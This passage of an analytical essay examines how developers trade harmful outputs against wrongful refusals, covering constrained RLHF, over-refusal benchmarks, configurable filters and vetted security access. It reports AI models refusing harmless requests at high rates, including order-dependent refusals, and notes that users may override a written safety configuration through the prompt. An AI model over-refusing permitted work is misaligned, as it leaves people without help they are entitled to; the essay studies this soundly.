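A ceiling avoids asking anyone for a cost ratio, but it still implies one. Let H be the number of harmful outputs, W the number of wrongful refusals and h the ceiling. The developer wants the lowest W for which H is at most h. The standard way to solve such a problem is to minimise

W + λ(H − h),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price for each harmful output above the ceiling. Because λh doesn't depend on the model, this is the same as minimising the total cost with R = λ. The solution raises λ until the ceiling holds, and λ ends up as the number of additional refusals that the last prevented harmful output costs. With the three versions and their mixtures, the results per 10,000 requests are as follows.

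| Ceiling on harmful outputs | Best choice | Wrongful refusals | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Lenient | 180 | 0 |
| 7 | Half lenient, half middle | 315 | 45 |
| 3 | Half middle, half strict | 765 | 315 |
| 1 | None | – | No finite value |

A small change in the ceiling can therefore multiply the implied ratio. The regulator's 0.3% cap applies only to risky requests, which make up 1,000 of the 10,000 here, so it allows three harmful outputs. With only two versions, the developer could not meet both this cap and the hospital's limit, but adding the middle version makes that possible. The cap implies a ratio of 315, while the regulator's own ratio is R = 99. At that ratio, the regulator should prefer the middle version outright, so its cap requires refusals that it doesn't consider worthwhile.

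The implied ratio also changes as the model improves. If the developer reduces the strict version's wrongful refusals from 1,080 to 600, the same ceiling implies R = 75. The ceiling is then looser than the regulator's ratio would justify. Whoever sets a ceiling should therefore calculate the implied ratio for the current model and recalculate it after each major improvement.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this method to train a language model. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From these labels the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They then trained the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a ceiling.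 λ rose when the average cost was above the ceiling, which put more weight on harmlessness, and fell when it was below.

After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small model, the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human and GPT-4 judges also rated the replies as more helpful. Dai and colleagues did not separately report how often the final model refused harmless requests.

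They also compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same best solution. The moving multiplier's advantage presumably comes from finding that value automatically and adjusting the weight during training.

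The multiplier λ in Safe RLHF applies to scores, not counts of errors, so it is not itself an R. Suppose λ is 2, a harmful answer has a cost score 6 points above that of a refusal, and any answer, harmful or harmless, earns 1.5 more points of reward than a refusal. A harmful answer then scores 2 × 6 − 1.5 = 10.5 points below a refusal, and a wrongful refusal scores 1.5 points below a harmless answer if the two have the same cost score, so R is 10.5 / 1.5 = 7. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, divides the training losses by 1 + λ, which makes the multiplier act as a relative weight. At λ = 9, harm has nine tenths of the total weight and helpfulness one tenth.

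A ceiling on the average cost is also weaker than a ceiling on the number of harmful outputs. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a ceiling on the average an expected safety constraint, but defines an individual answer as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero, so they meet a ceiling of zero even though one is seriously harmful.

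Later work has tried to make the ceiling more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its ceiling, and offers a method that does so with a chosen probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off as it writes its answer, which would suit parties who expect to revise their ceiling.

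The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't set a ceiling on harmful outputs either. It also sets no cost ratio, so developers are free to choose both. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and to large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so it doesn't cover the lock question. Developers who sign that chapter commit to define when they consider each such risk acceptable, mainly by what a model can do, and to justify their criteria. They also commit not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

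### Wrongful refusals in current models

The downside of deferring to the most risk-averse party depends on how many harmless requests cautious models refuse. This is still usually measured with two older test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest contains safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench covers a broader range of harmless requests that sound toxic, and OR-Bench-Hard contains those closest to the boundary.

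Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested four open models on 100 English prompts from each set. The models refused 7% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, 1% to 3% of the OR-Bench prompts and 10% to 22% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Not all of these refusals come from safety training, since an abliterated copy of one model, Llama 3.3, still refused 8% of the XSTest prompts.

In August 2026, Jordan found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that the older test sets were close to saturated, with few refusals left to measure. On OR-Bench-Hard, which was an exception, the provider's safety filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for about three quarters of the lost answers, and a lower training weight in the model would not change the filter.

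Refusal rates can be much higher in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These figures come from only 12 prompts, each sent five times, so they are weak evidence about biology questions in general. On the full set, which also included riskier prompts, Opus 4.7 refused 97.2%, while models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1%. Reframing the prompts raised the Amazon model's refusal rate to 86.7%.

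Some refusals don't correspond to any cost ratio. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models choices between a gamble and a sure outcome. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome came first. The order doesn't change the probability of harm, so a model with a consistent threshold would treat both versions alike. The earlier Claude Opus 5 refused none of these questions, which suggests that excess caution can return in a new model after an older one lacked it. The researchers couldn't investigate the cause because the filter's refusals came without a reason.

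None of these measurements shows how many harmful outputs the refusals prevented, so they can't be used to calculate a break-even ratio. A party with R = 999 might accept many of the refusals if they blocked enough attacks, but it has no reason to accept refusals that depend on the order of two options.

### Unequal costs across languages

The same level of caution can also affect language groups differently. Yoon and colleagues translated the three test sets into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, then compared each model with its abliterated copy. Their measure, Safety Cost, is roughly the percentage of comparisons in which another language model rated the copy's answer more helpful, with ties counting as half. It captures answers that leave out useful detail as well as outright refusals.

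| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average difference in the other languages | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety has consistently greater downsides for users of languages other than English, but the averages clearly support this for only two of the four models. The researchers attribute Qwen3's different result to safety training that often fails to work outside English. Their data on harmful requests only partly support this explanation. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of these requests in Korean and 6.7% in English, but only 3.5% in Chinese.

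A Safety Cost below 50 means the judge generally preferred the original model. For Gemma 3, this was true even in the other languages, where the average was about 37. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing languages than for measuring the total loss from added safety.

The difference for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 seems to come largely from safety training. On ordinary instructions that don't look dangerous, the difference fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Much of the loss on XSTest and OR-Bench came from less informative answers rather than refusals, so a developer that only counts refusals would miss that part of the loss.

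Chinese speakers using Gemma 3 had a Safety Cost 16 points higher than English speakers, yet the model gave them unsafe answers to 7.9% of harmful requests, compared with 5.4% in English. A stricter setting for everyone might reduce unsafe answers but could also widen the gap in Safety Cost. A developer that defers to a cautious party should therefore measure both unsafe answers and wrongful refusals in every language the model supports, because a model may meet a limit on unsafe answers in English but exceed it in Chinese, even while Chinese speakers have a higher Safety Cost.

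## Separate ratios for different contexts and users

A developer can keep several ratios instead of reducing all the stated ones to one number, and choose which applies according to the subject, the product or the person asking. There are four main arrangements, and a developer can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses R | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By subject or setting | The developer | Requests for home addresses get a higher ratio than questions about locks |
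| By business | The company that builds a product on the model | A game studio allows more violent dialogue |
| By user | Each user | An adult chooses franker answers about medicines |
| By vetting | The developer, after checking who the user is | A security tester gets help attacking a client's system |

If the developer sets a ratio for each subject, the parties still have to agree on each number, by a median or some other rule. Letting businesses or users choose avoids that negotiation but leaves out anyone who has no setting to change, such as people whose homes are burgled.

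### What a single ratio loses

Suppose a supplier of locksmiths' tools and a homework service for teenagers build on the same model. The supplier's ratio is 4 and the homework service's is 99, so their decision thresholds are 0.2 and 0.01. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 19.9, which gives a threshold of 0.048.

| Request | Supplier (R = 4) | Homework service (R = 99) | Shared ratio (R = 19.9) |
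|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| p = 0.02 | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

Under the shared ratio, the model refuses the supplier's p = 0.1 request, which the supplier wants answered, and answers the homework service's p = 0.02 request, which the service wants refused. The supplier's expected loss is 0.9 per request instead of the 0.4 it would have been with an answer. For the homework service, answering gives an expected loss of 1.98, compared with 0.98 for refusing. Over 1,000 such requests each, the shared ratio adds losses equivalent to 500 wrongful refusals for the supplier and 1,000 for the homework service.

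No other single ratio would satisfy both the supplier and the homework service. With a lower ratio, the model would refuse fewer of the supplier's requests but answer more of the requests the homework service wants refused. Raising it would do the opposite.

Context can also change p, and that alone doesn't call for a second ratio. If nearly all of the supplier's customers are locksmiths, p for the lock question might be 0.001 in the supplier's product and 0.05 on a public website. A model with R = 99 everywhere would answer the supplier's customers and refuse the website's visitors, provided its input showed which product it was running in. A developer should therefore first find out whether two businesses disagree about how bad the errors are or just serve different people.

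### Adjustable filters

The simplest way to offer several settings is to put a filter around the model and let each business decide how much the filter blocks. Google does this in the Gemini API, which other companies use to build on its Gemini models. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, a business that chooses "Block few" for hate speech blocks only content with a high probability of being hate speech. Google suggests that a company writing video-game dialogue might allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. These filters are off by default, because Google considers the model's own behaviour adequate for most uses.

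Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes filters that sort content by severity. The strictest setting blocks content of low, medium and high severity, and the loosest ordinary setting blocks only high-severity content.

Expected cost depends on both probability and severity, so a filter that uses only one of them can make avoidable mistakes. Suppose one message has a 90% chance of being a mild insult, with R = 0.05, and another has a 5% chance of being a real threat, with R = 99. The filter should let the first message through, because the expected cost is 0.045 if it does and 0.1 if it blocks the message. It should block the second, because the expected cost is 4.95 if it lets the message through and 0.95 if it doesn't. A filter that blocks only high-probability content gets both cases wrong. A filter based on severity alone gets both right, but it would also block a message with a 0.05%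 chance of being a threat, which isn't worth blocking even at R = 99.

### Written configurations

Some settings are hard to express as a threshold. For example, a game studio may want to allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework called CoSA for such cases. An authorised person at the business writes a safety configuration, a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce. The developer reviews it, corrects it if necessary, and adds it to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The business's users can use the adapted model but cannot edit the configuration.

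A configuration mainly changes which answers count as harmful. The game studio's configuration in effect sets R to zero for fight scenes and leaves it high for severed limbs. It doesn't specify how much doubt to tolerate when it is unclear whether an answer would count as harmful, although a business could try to add a ratio to the text.

Models don't reliably follow such configurations without special training, so the researchers created training data in four steps:

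1. They sorted risky prompts into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A configuration can allow any combination of the eight, which gives 256 combinations, and ten templates turned these into 2,560 written configurations.
2. They paired each prompt with four configurations, chosen so that some allowed what the prompt asked for and others did not.
3. They collected several responses to each pair, some from a model whose refusals they had largely removed. Each response received 3 penalty points for every category of disallowed risk, 1 point for not answering, and 0.1 for every category of allowed risk.
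4. They trained the model on 122,000 pairs of responses to prefer the one with fewer points. The preferred response never contained a disallowed risk.

The training uses the points only to decide which response in a pair is better. The points appear to imply a cost ratio R of about 2.2, because an answer with one disallowed risk scores 2 points worse than a refusal, and refusing an allowed request scores 0.9 points worse than an answer with one allowed risk. But raising the penalty for a disallowed risk from 3 to 300 would have left the pairs, and therefore the trained model, unchanged.

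Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method by scoring each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, then making the score negative if the configuration didn't allow the response. A plain refusal scored zero. The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on configurations that appeared in training. In the last row, the trained model also acts as the filter, replacing each response it classifies as disallowed with a refusal.

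| Method | CoSA-Score | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration plus five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| CoSA training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| CoSA training plus a filter | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% |

The score treats a disallowed answer as being as bad as a missed allowed one, so it ranks the methods for a party with R = 1, and other parties may rank them differently. Compared with putting examples in the prompt, CoSA training adds 23.4 helpful, allowed answers and 3.4 disallowed ones per 100 prompts, which is an improvement only for parties with R below 6.9. Adding the filter to CoSA training loses 6.5 allowed answers and prevents 2.2 disallowed ones, so parties with R above 3 should add it even though it lowers the score. Of the three methods, the developer in the lock example, with R = 9, should choose training plus the filter,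 and the regulator, with R = 99, should choose examples in the prompt. The test prompts came from a collection written to provoke harmful answers. Ordinary traffic has fewer disallowed requests, so CoSA training would suit parties with higher ratios there too.

The trained model did somewhat worse on configurations involving risks that the researchers had left out of training, where 42.8% of its answers were helpful and allowed and 8.0% were disallowed. It still did better on the researchers' score than the prompt with examples. In a separate test, specialists wrote 200 prompts for five realistic clients, including a prosecutor and a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. Asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the model configured for the publisher wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. One human annotator judged 77% of the 200 answers helpful and allowed, and 8% helpful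 but disallowed.

Removing a model's refusals does not have the same effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o until it seldom refused and gave it the same configurations. It then gave helpful but disallowed answers to 24.1% of prompts, compared with 0.8% for ordinary GPT-4o, although its general ability to follow instructions had hardly changed.

The configuration is only text in the prompt, so a user may try to override it with their own text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their models as robust, citing four general safety tests on which the average share of safe answers stayed at 98.7%. Those tests used an ordinary system prompt with no configuration, so they do not measure how easily a user could tamper with one.

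### Classifiers that read a policy

A business can also put the written rules into the filter instead of the model. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models for this purpose, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download. They label content according to a written policy that the business supplies, so the business can change its rules by editing the text. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, learns its policy from labelled examples and needs new ones whenever the policy changes.

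In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, both versions have an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation test that OpenAI made in 2022, ahead of the 79.8% for the much larger GPT-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a test based on chatbot conversations, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly behind its 81.0%. The F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful items the classifier flags, FP is the number of harmless items it flags and FN is the number of harmful items it misses. The formula treats the two errors alike, so it can't tell a business which classifier suits its ratio. Suppose that one classifier misses 3 of 100 harmful items and wrongly flags 37 harmless ones, while another misses 25 and wrongly flags 6. Both have an F1 score of 82.9%. At R = 1 the second has the lower total cost, 31 against 40. At R = 99 its cost is 2,481 and the first classifier's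 is 334.

The models also produce a label, not a probability that a business could compare with its own threshold, so a business that wants more caution has to write a stricter policy and test the result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and where explanations matter more than speed. OpenAI warns that they can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. A business can easily rewrite a policy, but the classifier may not apply the new version accurately. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model reached 46.3% accuracy on an internal OpenAI test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

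### Tests of user-specific safety

A user's circumstances can call for more caution, although settings for individual users are usually discussed as a way to loosen restrictions. A dose of a common painkiller that is safe for most adults can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a test in which what counts as safe depends on the user's profile. Kim and colleagues tested 18 widely used models and concluded that current models failed to act safely by such standards. The models did better when they reasoned in steps before answering. Newer models may also do better, but the results give developers reason to check whether a model uses profiles before relying on them to protect users.

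### What companies let others change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document describing how its models should behave, distinguishes root-level rules from defaults. Users and developers (here, the businesses that build on OpenAI's models) can override the defaults but not the root-level rules. OpenAI aims to give users as much freedom to customise the assistant as is "safe and feasible". When instructions conflict, the model follows what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a chain of command. In an earlier version, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, instructions from the platform ranked above those from developers, which ranked above those from users. A user can therefore loosen only the restrictions that both OpenAI and the developer let users change.

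Anthropic relies more on the judgement of its model, Claude, but keeps a short list of "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, such as give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic explains that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in unforeseen situations, so it reserves them for a few high-stakes behaviours. No user or business can get a lower ratio for these behaviours by describing a special context.

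Google's limits are similar. According to its *Understand and configure safety settings*, businesses can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Built-in protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons are always active. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that customers of its cloud service also cannot configure the filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

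Microsoft has required approval for some of the loosest filter settings. According to *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, every customer could change the severity thresholds and even turn off jailbreak detection, but needed approval to turn the content filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers at the time of the guide. In certain uses, customers also had to keep some filters on to retain Microsoft's protection against copyright claims, so a business that turned those filters off took on some of the legal risk itself.

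Most of the protections that nobody can switch off concern people outside the conversation, such as abused children and the targets of weapons or cyberattacks. Within those limits, businesses have most of the control, but a business may face lawsuits over harmful outputs while its users suffer most of the harm from refusals. A shop's customers can go elsewhere if its assistant refuses too much, but people who need a benefits office usually can't, so the office has little reason to lower a ratio that is too high.

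### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Computer security is the clearest current case of looser settings for vetted users, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. In August 2026, many defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading models, according to Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, its programme for approved security professionals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual filters around them. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to specialise in security work and refuse less.

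OpenAI measured how often each combination completed requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login or linking several software flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused. On Jordan's borderline prompts for Claude Opus 5, by contrast, the filter caused most of the lost answers. A developer therefore has to find out whether the filter or the model's own training causes the refusals before promising a looser setting. OpenAI's test covers only advanced requests, so Daybreak Blue may help more with routine work such as reviewing code. The test also doesn't measure how many of the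 completed requests would have been harmful if an attacker had sent them.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, more tightly. It was the first model OpenAI classed as having critical cyber capabilities, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers can use the model for advanced security work at first, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security services as a critical source of revenue, so the company earns money from the defenders it chooses to trust.

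OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The company expects its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warns that they may interrupt legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear to involve security.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another security model, trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited number of those customers. It also reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed. If attackers have such models, a refusal prevents less harm and R should be lower, but only for tasks on which the open models are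 about as good as the restricted model.

### Should users set their own ratio?

Vetting still leaves the decision with the developer. The case for letting users decide for themselves rests on four premises:

1. People differ in how much they value an answer and how much they fear the harm, and each person knows their own view best.
2. The user bears the cost of both errors.
3. The user understands the risk well enough to choose.
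4. The setting affects only the conversations of the person who chose it.

If all four are true, the ratios don't need to be combined. Someone with R = 4 and someone with R = 99 can each have the model they want, and neither has reason to object to the other's choice.

A question about one's own medication nearly meets these conditions. Suppose a user asks whether they can take a painkiller with their blood-pressure tablets, and the answer has a 5% chance of leading them to hurt themselves. If the model refuses, the user stays in pain or has to call a pharmacist, and if it answers and they misjudge the dose, they are the one who falls ill. The model should answer at R = 4 and refer them to the pharmacist at R = 99, and it is hard to see why a stranger's ratio should count.

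The weakest premise in the argument for letting users set their own ratio is that they understand the risk. Someone in a suicidal crisis might lower their ratio when they most need protection. One safeguard is to apply stricter settings immediately and looser ones only after a day or two. The user also may not bear the consequences of both errors, for example when the question is about someone else's tablets.

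For a question about how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the argument fails because other people would bear almost all of the harm. Suppose a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm to the researcher who asked, and a harmful output does 1 unit to the researcher and 999,999 to everyone else. The researcher may sincerely state R = 1, counting only the harm to themselves, and would want an answer unless the chance of harm exceeded one half. Counting the harm to everyone, including the other people who could die, gives a ratio of a million and a threshold of about one in a million.

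A personal setting also sorts people by intent. If one in 10,000 people who ask the pathogen question means harm, and all of them choose the loosest setting while only a tenth of the harmless users do, then about one in 1,000 people on that setting means harm, ten times the share among everyone who asks.

The lock question lies between these two cases. With personal settings, both professional users and burglars could choose R = 1 and get their answers, and third parties would still suffer the burglaries. Personal settings would end the disagreement among users, but only by ignoring the third parties' ratio of 999.

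People outside the conversation can also have reason to object to a strict setting. For example, a parent who has chosen very cautious answers about medicines may later need urgent advice for a poisoned child. A developer could let users raise their ratios freely but have the model give a poison-control number at every setting.

A developer can use surveys about personal moderation controls, such as filters that hide insults on social media, to estimate how many users would want a similar control for an assistant. These surveys are weaker evidence on whether users should have one, because hiding insults mainly changes what one user reads, while loosening an assistant's restrictions may affect what that user can do to others.

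### False claims of identity and the cost of checking

Settings that depend on who the user is give people a reason to lie. A claim such as "I'm a locksmith" changes the odds that a request is harmful as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of harmful users who make the claim / share of harmless users who make it).

For the lock question, the odds start at 1 to 19. If 60% of harmless users and 30% of burglars say they are locksmiths, the odds among people who make that claim fall to 1 to 38, and p falls from 5% to 2.6%. Once burglars learn that the claim works and make it as often as harmless users do, p returns to 5%. Models may also refuse more often when users make such claims, as Borges and colleagues found for security work.

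Professional licences are harder to fake. If a licence check passes 95% of harmless users and 2% of burglars, then p, the share of burglars, is about 0.11% among those who pass. The regulator would now accept an answer because its threshold is 1%, but the third parties, whose threshold is 0.1%, would still narrowly prefer a refusal.

The check disadvantages honest people who fail it. If everyone who asks has to apply, about 51% of those who fail are burglars, and even the professional users would want the model to refuse that group. The other 49% are harmless people who may only lack the right documents. In practice, many harmless users would never apply, so the share of burglars among people without approval would be much closer to the original 5%.

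Checking users also reduces their privacy. OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity verification, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, and began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts in September 2026. The Vanguard USA reports that customers can keep their Daybreak data out of model training, but this does not stop the monitoring. A large security company can probably accept monitoring more easily than an independent researcher who investigates spyware used by a government. For questions about medicines, a personal setting may require a health profile, and a leak would then expose the person's illness along with their questions.

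A developer could reduce the loss of privacy by having a professional body confirm that a user holds a licence without passing on the user's name. The developer would still need a way to withdraw access after misuse, such as a code that the professional body issues and can cancel. The less the developer can monitor, the less the check deters a licensed user from misusing the model, so stronger privacy may justify a somewhat higher ratio.

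### Defaults and outer limits

Even with these settings, the developer needs a default ratio, because many people will never open a settings page and others use an assistant without an account. To set the default for the lock question, the developer still has to combine the five parties' ratios by some rule, such as the median, which gives 9.

The developer also has to decide how far users and businesses can move from the default ratio. Where users bear most of the harm, as with questions about their own medication, the developer can permit a wide range of ratios. Where others bear it, the lowest permitted ratio matters more than the default, because the people most likely to cause harm will choose it. For the most severe harms, the developer may permit no change from the default, which follows the argument for deferring to the most cautious party.

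Suppose the lowest permitted ratio for lock questions is 9. The threshold is then 0.1, so a locksmith who would prefer R = 1 gets an answer to a request with p = 0.05 but not to a more suspicious one with p = 0.3. If the third parties persuaded the developer to raise the minimum to 99, the model would refuse every request with p = 0.05 unless the user passed a licence check. The parties will therefore argue over the minimum much as they would over a single ratio, with the same reasons to exaggerate. The developer could set the minimum at the median of the parties' proposed values, giving extra weight to the people who bear the harm.

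The developer should set the minimum ratio for the loosest setting using the share of harmful requests among people who choose that setting, not the share in all traffic. If 5% of all lock questions come from burglars but 20% of those on the loosest setting do, even a minimum of 9 makes the model refuse a typical lock question on that setting. An honest locksmith would get an answer on the default setting and a refusal on the loosest one, unless the developer offered locksmiths a way to prove who they were.

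## Whether a training weight delivers the agreed ratio

If a developer trains a model with the agreed ratio R as the weight, the model should in theory refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + R). This assumes that the weight changes only how the model uses its estimates of that probability, not how good they are. Experiments with image classifiers cast doubt on that assumption, and training a chat model adds steps at which the ratio can change.

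### Weighted training in two image tasks

Autor and colleagues started from a medical example. A missed case of pneumonia can be fatal, while a false alarm inconveniences the patient, so they supposed that a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm and compared two ways of applying that ratio. In weighted training, the network learns from a loss that counts pneumonia images 99 times as heavily as the others. In the other method, it learns from the ordinary logarithmic loss, and the researchers apply the weighting formula to its outputs afterwards. The two methods would give identical results if the network learned equally well under both.

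The first task used a deep neural network and 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. The second used a vision transformer, which is related to the networks behind chat assistants, and pictures of everyday objects from the CIFAR collections. The researchers trained every version five times and scaled the weights so that both methods had the same expected loss before any learning. The table gives the averages.

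| Class with the weight of 99 | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Value of decisions, weighted training | Value of decisions, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
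| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower weighted loss for every class than weighted training did, even though weighted training minimises that loss directly. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower weighted loss than the best of the five weighted runs. The value of the final decisions improved less, by 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two other conditions, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold.

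A developer who trains without weights still needs the adjustment to account for the ratio. On pneumonia, a network trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse on the weighted measures than one trained with weights.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks. A network has to learn how likely each class is and choose an output based on what it has learned. A weight of 99 produces the right choices but can reduce the reward for learning.

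With that weight, an image with a 20% chance of pneumonia should get an output of 0.961, and one with an 80% chance should get 0.997. These outputs are so close that telling the two images apart hardly lowers the loss. Suppose a network gives a group of images a 50% chance, and more training could split them into equal groups at 20% and 80%. Under the ordinary loss, the split lowers the average from 0.693 to 0.500. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which keep the 99 to 1 ratio and average 1, it lowers the average from 0.056 to 0.048. That is less than a twentieth of the improvement under the ordinary loss. Multiplying both weights by a constant doesn't help, because engineers would normally offset it by making each training step smaller.

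This explanation is incomplete because the threshold at R = 99 is 1%, so a doctor would treat both groups as pneumonia, and distinguishing 20% from 80% has no direct value. The distinction matters only if learning coarse distinctions helps the network make fine ones near 1%, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the experiments. Autor and colleagues also note that weighting increases the reward for learning at extreme probabilities, so it could be better where early learning is very easy.

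Chance may also have contributed. Only around 190 of the training X-rays, about 0.3%, showed pneumonia. With a weight of 99, these images make up nearly a quarter of the total weight, so peculiarities in a few of them could mislead the network. A related explanation is that unweighted estimates are generally more precise. Autor and colleagues reject it because the unadjusted network did worse. But that network lacked the correction for R, so its poor result doesn't show that its estimates were less precise.

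The study is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, circulated before peer review. Its two tasks also have a fixed list of labels and one correct label per image, while a chat model writes free text and its users may rephrase a request after a refusal. Autor and colleagues leave interactive settings to future work.

Their result may also be weaker for a choice between only two options, such as answering and refusing. When three of the four researchers earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, the effect was statistically significant but small in practice. The four also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and others, which concluded that including costs in the decision matters more than the stage at which they are included. The evidence for adjusting afterwards is therefore strongest for a filter that sorts requests into many kinds of harm.

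Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training but had less effect as training continued. Once a network can fit every training example, it can bring the loss on all of them close to zero whatever their weights, so the weights no longer determine the boundary it learns between classes. Some standard methods of limiting overfitting restored part of the effect, but a developer would have no obvious way to know how strongly to apply them to get a given ratio. The weights still had a clear effect in the pneumonia test, where the best results came within the first ten passes through the data.

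### From a penalty to a chat model's refusals

To apply a penalty of R for each harmful output and 1 for each wrongful refusal, the developer needs a way to decide which responses were harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method OpenAI developed for this. They warn that human labelers without precise instructions can produce data that make a model overly cautious or judgmental. In their method, a language model grades responses against a set of rules about desired and undesired behaviour, for example that refusals should not be judgmental.

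The method reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Mu and colleagues attribute the gain to a better balance between usefulness and safety. But F1 weights both kinds of error equally, so it can't confirm that training produced a particular ratio.

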